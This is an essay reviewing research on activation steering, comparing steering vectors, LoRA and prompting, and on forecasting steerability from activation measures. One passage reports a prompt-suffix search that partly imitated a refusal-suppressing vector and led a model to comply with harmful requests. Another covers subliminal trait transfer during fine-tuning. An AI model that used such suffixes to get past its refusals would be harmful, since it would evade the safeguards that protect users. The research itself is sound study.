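Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared LoRA with what they call a shift adapter, which is a trained steering vector for every layer. Like an ordinary steering vector, it adds the same numbers whatever the input. Training chooses those numbers to make the example responses more likely, as in fine-tuning. These are their results for the 500 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-2B:

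| Method | Average score (0–2) | Concepts with a score above zero |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.914 | 446 |
| Trained shift | 0.867 | 435 |
| Difference of means, every layer | 0.207 | 132 |
| Difference of means, layer 20 | 0.180 | 90 |

The trained shift scores within 6% of LoRA, while the best difference of means scores less than a quarter of what LoRA does. The two trained methods also had an advantage in the last column, because they were run with three random seeds and the difference of means was run with only one.

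Gröger and colleagues do not report a correlation across concepts, but their counts limit how much the two methods' failures can overlap. The difference of means scored zero on 368 concepts and LoRA scored zero on 54, so LoRA must have scored above zero on at least 314 of the 368, or 85%. On this benchmark, a concept's failure with the difference of means is very little reason to expect fine-tuning to fail.

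A zero score from the difference of means is also little reason to give up on steering. By the same arithmetic, the trained shift scored above zero on at least 303 concepts where the difference of means scored zero. Most of these concepts have a vector that works, but averaging doesn't find it. In tests on other behaviors, Gröger and colleagues found that rotating a trained shift by 50 degrees typically halved its effect, so a vector that points only roughly the right way can be much weaker.

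The counts are much less informative about whether LoRA and the trained shift fail on the same concepts. The correlation between success on one and success on the other could be anywhere from −0.13, if none of LoRA's 54 failures are among the trained shift's 65, to 0.90, if all of them are. Gröger and colleagues could settle this from the scores they already have, although each concept's score comes from only two test instructions and will be very noisy.

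They do report separate results for nine other behaviors, averaged over 18 models. For each behavior, they compare the trained shift with the best of six vectors computed without training, including the difference of means. Scores for the first four behaviors measure how closely the output matches the target, with zero for the unsteered model, and the rest are the share of exact matches:

| Behavior | Trained shift | Best untrained vector |
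|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Copy the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Give the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Conditional echo | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Letter cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Word lookup table | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The Spearman correlation over all nine behaviors is 0.68, but the four styles and the five rules use different scores, so this isn't reliable evidence that the same behaviors are hard for both methods. The four styles come in the same order for both methods, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the correlation for the five rules is −0.5. Nine behaviors are too few to say which pattern is typical.

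### How similar the methods are inside the model

There is a good reason to expect some agreement between steering and fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues measured the change that fine-tuning makes to the activations for each input x and split it into two parts:

h_tuned(x) − h_base(x) = shared part + part specific to x

The shared part of what LoRA adds is the average change over all inputs, so it acts exactly like a steering vector. Keeping only this part preserved 86% of LoRA's gain on the nine behaviors. If fine-tuning mostly adds a constant vector, a concept that no constant vector can steer should usually be harder to fine-tune as well.

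Fine-tuning can make changes that adding a constant vector can't, and sometimes those changes are needed. Gröger and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA produced 40 to 42 of them, while a trained constant vector produced only 7 or 8 and the shared part of LoRA's change produced none on its own. After 105 billion tokens, LoRA produced all 42 and the trained vector 38 to 41. So a concept can be easy to fine-tune much earlier in pretraining than training can find a constant vector that produces it.

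Prompting improved much less between the two stages. With two example answers in the prompt, the model produced 6 to 13 of the writing systems at the early stage, about as many as with the trained shift, but only 17 to 21 at the later stage. In experiments by She and colleagues, by contrast, prompting could bring out anger before steering could. However, they used instruction-tuned copies of the model and compared prompting with an untrained vector.

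Prompting also seems to work less like adding a constant vector than fine-tuning does. When Gröger and colleagues put examples in the prompt, the shared part of the change preserved less of the gain than LoRA's did and was nearly at right angles to LoRA's. So I expect concepts that are hard to steer to be hard to fine-tune more often than they are hard to prompt. This is a guess from the mechanism, and nobody seems to have tested it across many concepts.

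In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat a prompt as a form of steering. They trained simple replacements that imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. Each replacement uses a single direction but, unlike an ordinary steering vector, varies its strength from token to token. The replacements compared well with prompting on AxBench and on personas. Prompting remained better on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as formatting rules. A single direction could not represent complex instructions.

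This suggests that concepts differ in whether a single steering vector can replace a prompt. For a persona or topic, a vector may be able to reproduce most of the prompt's effect, so if steering failed, that would suggest the wrong vector or the wrong strengths. No single vector can reproduce the effect of a prompt that gives a complicated instruction, so prompting should succeed there even though steering fails.

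*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) searched for text that has the same effect as a steering vector for two behaviors. A suffix added to the prompt imitated a vector for answering in German almost perfectly, but it only partly imitated a vector that suppresses refusal. The suffix often stopped the model from using typical refusal phrases, but it did less well on a stricter test of whether the model complied with the harmful request.

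In this small direct test, whether a prompt could do what a vector does depended on the concept. The test doesn't show that refusal is hard to change with prompts in general, since the search may have missed a better suffix. Two behaviors are also too few to show whether behaviors that are hard to steer tend to be hard to prompt.

### Forecasting the result of fine-tuning

If steering and fine-tuning rely on similar directions, measurements of the activations might also predict how well fine-tuning works. Gröger and colleagues tested this with six rules that assign one of three answers to a list of made-up words, for example by the first letter or the number of vowels. Before training, they checked whether a linear classifier could predict the right answer from the base model's activations. They then trained a shift for each rule on four models.

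The classifier's accuracy correlated strongly with the trained shift's accuracy (Pearson 0.98, Spearman 0.84). Both figures mostly reflect two clusters. On three rules, the classifier and the shift did well on every model, and on the other three, both stayed close to the chance level of 0.33. Two such clusters would give a Spearman correlation of about 0.75 even if the order within each were random. The classifier is therefore very good at identifying rules that a constant vector can't teach, but there is little evidence that it can rank the others.

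This is consistent with the finding that accurate classifiers often make poor steering directions, because Gröger and colleagues used the classifier only to check whether the model already represents the answer. They used training to find the vector.

The forecast is less useful for LoRA. On the vowel rule, the classifier and the trained shift were both near chance, with the trained shift scoring 0.37 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.36 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A large LoRA scored 0.55 and 0.52, respectively. These scores are poor, but fine-tuning had evidently started to teach the models something the classifier could not detect in them.

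Other researchers use activation directions to predict how training data will change a model's personality. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which they computed by contrasting activations under prompts that ask a model to show or suppress a trait. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), these vectors can identify training data that will give a model the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how the vectors also predict and control personality changes from fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. If such training adds a constant vector αv to the activations, where v is a persona vector, it is the same operation as steering with v at strength α.

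*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides more direct evidence for that kind of match. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data that seems unrelated to the trait, in this case number sequences. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the change in the student's activations became closely aligned with the teacher's steering vector for every trait tested. When the teacher didn't have the trait, alignment stayed at about 0.1.

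These studies predict the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model, but not which traits will need the most data or can't be fine-tuned into a model at all. For example, a persona vector could be very good at detecting sycophantic training data even if sycophancy were no easier to fine-tune than any other trait.

### The experiment that is missing

No study in this literature seems to report how strongly the methods' scores correlate across individual concepts, although studies on AxBench already produce most of the data needed to check. Researchers could measure this by applying a steering vector, a prompt and LoRA to the same model for each of a few hundred concepts, and recording each method's gain over the unmodified model, counting only responses that stay fluent and on topic.

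Testing each method fairly means searching for the best steering strength for each concept and trying several prompts, since one fixed template may fail because of its wording. Difference-of-means vectors and trained vectors should count as separate methods. Otherwise, a failure to find the right vector would look like a property of the concept.

Scores must also have room to vary on most concepts. If LoRA succeeds on almost every concept, its correlation with steering will be low because it rarely fails. The number of examples fine-tuning needs might be a better measure of difficulty. Yang and colleagues train their methods on 6, 12, 36, 72 and 144 examples per concept, but they report how quickly each method improves on average, not which concepts take more examples to learn.

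To correct for noise in the scores, one would split each concept's test questions into two halves. The correlation between a method's scores on the two halves gives the reliability of a half-length test. One would then correlate steering scores on one half with prompting scores on the other, using a different judge for each if possible, so that odd questions or a biased judge can't create agreement. Dividing this correlation by the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without noise. 500 concepts would give useful precision, since an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.38.

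Once those scores exist, checking whether SNR and direction consistency predict them would take little extra work. If a measure predicted the results of steering but not of LoRA, it would reflect problems with the averaged vector, whereas a measure that predicted both would reflect something about how the model represents the concept.

Output language would be a good place to start. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compares steering with prompting in 32 languages, using the same 70 questions in each. That is far more questions per concept than AxBench has, so the scores should be much more reliable. But languages are all one kind of concept, and if the same languages are hard both to steer and to prompt, that might reflect only how much text the model had seen in each.

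## Using a forecast to decide about a new concept

Someone who wants to steer a model toward a new concept has to decide whether a vector is worth trying and, once it exists, whether to rely on it. Measurements of the activations can inform both decisions, but they don't cover the response format, the damage to other abilities or the setting in which people will use the model. They work best as one step in a longer procedure:

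| Step | Problem it catches | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the outcome and the acceptable loss of quality | A standard that shifts to fit the results | Nobody can say beforehand what would count as failure |
| 2. Measure the unsteered model | No room for improvement, or a target token the model almost never considers | A score near the top of the scale, or a probability near zero |
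| 3. Collect contrastive pairs with balanced answer positions | A vector that partly represents the answer letter | Consistency is much higher within each letter than overall |
| 4. Compute consistency and separation, plus logit-lens accuracy for single-token targets | Pairs with no shared direction, or a direction that doesn't favor the target token | Values well below those of concepts that steer well on the same model |
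| 5. Steer on a few prompts at several strengths | A vector that later layers don't turn into the concept | No change at any strength, or incoherent text before the concept appears |
| 6. Test the chosen strength on held-out prompts | A strength that suited the trial prompts by luck | The success rate drops |

### Before steering

A forecast needs a numerical threshold for successful steering, and there is no agreed threshold for logit differences. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts a response as effectively steered if the logit difference moves by at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but notes that the shift needed for a meaningful change in behavior is not well established. This threshold is low, since a shift of 0.2 between two equally likely answers raises the probability of the intended one from 50% to only 55%.

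Whether a concept counts as steerable can depend on the threshold chosen. In Billa's controlled tests on Gemma-2-2B, steering raised the target's probability by at least 0.02 in 12 of 24 concept families, but by at least 0.05 in only 7.

The limit on lost quality should also be a fixed number. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), for example, discards any steering condition in which the task completion rate falls below 80%. A ratio of benefit to damage is not a good substitute, because a vector that does little good and little damage can still have a high ratio. Billa divides the target's gain in probability by the KL divergence that steering causes on 50 unrelated prompts. The ratio is 3.3 for Europe/Asia and 3.4 for even/odd, although steering raises the target's probability by 0.198 for the first and only 0.006 for the second.

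An ordinary prompt is also worth trying when measuring the unsteered model. If the prompt meets the standard from step 1, a vector may be unnecessary.

About 150 contrastive pairs usually give a stable vector. For single-token targets, Billa warns that fewer than ten prompts for the target answer may not give a clean direction.

There seems to be no published cutoff for consistency or SNR, and both depend on how the researcher wrote the pairs. A researcher can compute them for a few concepts known to steer well or badly on the same model, using the same format and number of pairs, and compare the new concept's values with theirs.

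### The steering trial

The main risk in a short trial is testing the wrong strengths. In two of the three models that Fan and colleagues tested, probe vectors needed to be about 20 times as strong as difference-of-means vectors.

The differences between models can be even larger. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that the strength that produces half of the full effect in ordinary chat was 4.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,320 for Gemma 3 12B. Dividing the strength by the typical length of the activations reduced the spread across all usable tests from 479-fold to 22-fold, so this is a good way to choose a starting strength but not a final one. Repeatedly doubling the strength from there covers a wide range with few tests. Pinto requires at least five strengths that span at least a fourfold range and include the half-effect point.

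Testing a range of strengths that is too high can be as misleading as testing one that is too low. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo 2 7B, the effect was almost complete at strength 30 but vanished at 43. Someone who tried only 43 would conclude that the vector does nothing. Strength 30 would still fail on quality, because only 23% of the responses at that strength were coherent.

The trial also needs two controls. The first is a vector of the same length in a random direction. If it changes the output as much as the steering vector does, the effect has little to do with the concept. Pinto used at least five random directions in each test. The second control is a concept already known to steer well on the model, which checks that the code works.

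*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) shows why the second control matters. Liu tried to correct "overthinking", in which a model that usually answers a medical question correctly sometimes goes wrong in a long chain of reasoning. A classifier's ability to recognize these failures from the activations was weak but clearly better than chance, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger class.

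None of the 29 ways of steering with it improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 1,273 questions. Refusal steering worked in the same setup, so a programming error probably doesn't explain the failure.

A handful of prompts is enough to spot a strong effect but not to rule out a weak one. If steering fails on all 10 prompts tested, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If it fails on all 30 of 30 prompts, that limit falls to about 10%.

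### Held-out prompts and new settings

Picking the best steering strength and reporting its score on the same prompts exaggerates success. Suppose five strengths each have a true success rate of 40%, and each is tried on 10 prompts. If the results are independent, the best of the five will score about 58% on average. Testing the chosen strength on new prompts removes this bias.

The new prompts should also come from the setting where people will use the model. Pinto compared chat with tool-using agents, which work through several turns and receive tool descriptions and results. In one test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the half-effect strength fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in agent use, while in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9.

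Checking a single strength in the new setting isn't enough either. In all five cases where Pinto could compare the settings across strengths, steering worked better in agent use at some strengths and worse at others.

Logit-lens accuracy did not predict how the required steering strength would change from chat to an agent. Across four models, its average error was about seven times that of guessing the mean of the other models. Billa never claimed that it would predict this, but the result is a reason not to assume that a forecast made in chat applies to an agent.

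### Billa's cutoffs for single-token targets

Billa offers the clearest rule for deciding whether to try steering. If logit-lens accuracy stays below 0.05 at every layer, he expects difference-of-means steering to have a negligible effect. If accuracy peaks above 0.1, steering is likely viable. He set these cutoffs using Gemma-2-2B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 2.8B, and validated them on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, he used essentially the same concept families on all five models, so the validation doesn't show whether the cutoffs hold for new concepts.

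In support of the rule, he cites the correlation between peak accuracy and steering effect, which does not directly test either cutoff. His results for individual families on Gemma allow a rough check, here counting a gain of at least 0.05 in probability as success:

| Peak logit-lens accuracy | Families | Successes | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.024 |
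| Above 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 0.198 |

The lower cutoff works well here, so a family below it is probably not worth steering with a difference of means. Passing the upper cutoff raises the chance of success from 29% (7 of 24) to 58% (7 of 12), which is enough to justify trying a family, but steering still has to be tested. Results may be worse on new concepts because Gemma is one of the models Billa used to set the cutoffs.

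Billa estimates that the measurement takes about one-thirtieth of the compute needed to search every layer of a 32-layer model. The measurement takes one run per prompt plus about 10% for the extra calculations, while the search takes 32 runs.

A forecast saves less computation in practice. Steering at one layer doesn't change the activations of earlier layers, so a search can store those and recompute only the later ones, which roughly halves the work. Few people need to search every layer, and trying three strengths at a single late layer takes at most three runs per prompt.

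Billa also suggests screening concepts on a small model first. Logit-lens accuracy on one model correlated at 0.64 to 0.88 with steering effects on another. Accuracy measured on Qwen 2.5 1.5B correlated at 0.85 with steering effects on Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.88 with those on Qwen 2.5 7B. These correlations were nearly as high as those from measuring accuracy on the larger models themselves.

The small model can be too small, though, in which case a low score may only mean that it hasn't learned the answers. Among Pythia models, five of 23 families passed the 0.1 cutoff at 160 million parameters, and nine did at 6.9 billion. At the smallest size, the correlation between accuracy and steering effects in the same model was only 0.42.

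### From a correlation to a decision

A high correlation can come from a small sample. The usual way to compute an approximate interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n concepts. For a correlation of 0.86 from 24 concepts, z is 1.29 and its standard error is 0.22. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.87 to 1.72, which converts back to correlations of 0.70 to 0.94. If both quantities follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a forecast at the lower end orders two random concepts correctly about 75% of the time, and one at the upper end about 89%.

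Even if the correlation were known to be exactly 0.86, the forecast for any one concept would be imprecise. If the relationship is linear, the typical error is about half as large (√(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 0.51) as it would be from predicting the average for every concept.

A decision also requires a cutoff, and the correlation doesn't give the error rates at that cutoff. Two numbers do. Sensitivity is the share of steerable concepts that pass the test, and specificity is the share of unsteerable concepts that fail it. Suppose that 30 of 100 concepts are steerable and that both numbers are 80%:

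| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Not steerable | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Only 24 of the 38 concepts that pass (63%) are steerable. If 10 of the 100 were steerable, the same test would pass 26 concepts, of which eight (31%) would be steerable. Under a stricter standard for success in step 1, fewer concepts count as steerable, so a pass is weaker evidence unless the test becomes more accurate.

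In the first example, skipping the concepts that fail saves 62 trials but misses six steerable concepts, about one for every ten trials saved. That is worthwhile for a researcher who needs a few steerable traits from a long list, but not for someone who needs a particular trait, because a trial would show whether the model can be steered on it.

### Validation on whole concepts

The error rates have to come from concepts that were not used to choose the measure or the cutoff. Testing the same concepts at more layers does not replace testing new concepts. If two concepts are measured at 32 layers each, and one has both a higher SNR and higher steerability at every layer, the 64 points could give a correlation close to 1. But a measure unrelated to steerability would still rank two concepts correctly half the time.

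This is why Bhattarai and Alhanai's published intervals are probably too narrow. A better method is to resample whole datasets, so that all the layers of a dataset enter or leave the sample together.

SNR has no trained parts, so testing it on new questions from the same datasets is a reasonable way to estimate the correlation. A cutoff or a trained classifier can fit the peculiarities of particular concepts, so it needs testing on concepts that were not used to fit it. SteerBoost's macro-F1 fell from about 0.8 to 0.7 in such a test.

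Even that result may be optimistic for a new concept. Fan and colleagues chose the 30 held-out concepts at random within each level of abstraction, and their list contains many close relatives, such as "exactly 3 bullet points" and "exactly 5 bullet points", or the teacher and tutor personas. If one of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the classifier has already seen something very similar. Holding out groups of related concepts would be a harder test.

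Pinto's own forecast shows that a small sample can mislead. It correctly ranked four models, and then five, by how the half-effect strength changed between chat and agent use. For the next model, Gemma 3 12B, it predicted that agents would need a higher strength than chat, but the half-effect strength for agents was 62% of the one for chat.

A perfect ranking of four items is weak evidence, because a random measure achieves it one time in 24. Among 17 unrelated measures, at least one is more likely than not to achieve it by chance.

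Validating a forecast usefully takes many trials. With 30 steerable concepts in the test set, an observed sensitivity of 80% has a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%. If 30% of concepts are steerable, finding those 30 takes about 100 trials. If the forecast then saves 62 trials per 100 concepts, it must be used on about 160 more concepts to save as many trials as the validation took. The validation trials are not extra if someone wanted to steer those concepts anyway.

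### When a forecast saves work

For a single concept, a short trial is usually the better choice because it measures the outcome itself, in the right format and on the right model. It also takes little extra preparation, since consistency and SNR are computed from the same contrastive pairs used to build the vector. Computing these measures takes almost no compute once the activations are available, so the main question is whether a low value should stop someone from running the trial.

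For a long list of concepts, a forecast can greatly reduce the number of responses needed. Trying 10 prompts at five strengths takes 50 responses per concept, or 7,500 for 150 concepts. If 38% of the concepts passed a forecast, as in the example above, the number would fall to 2,850. The full search in ASTEER took 337,500 responses per model for difference-of-means vectors alone, so replacing a full search with a short trial avoids far more responses than adding a forecast to the short trial.

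The case for using a forecast is strongest when the target is a single token. A very low logit-lens accuracy is then a good reason to skip the trial, and the layer where accuracy peaks suggests where to steer. Forecasts could save even more work when each trial needs human raters or a long agent run, but there is little evidence that they work in those settings. SteerBoost can reduce the work of finding a steering strength if someone has already trained it for the model and steering method.

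The measurements are also useful after a failed trial. If consistency is high but steering has no effect, the next thing to try is a different layer or range of strengths. If consistency is low even among pairs with the same answer letter, more pairs of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the time is better spent on a trained vector or a prompt.
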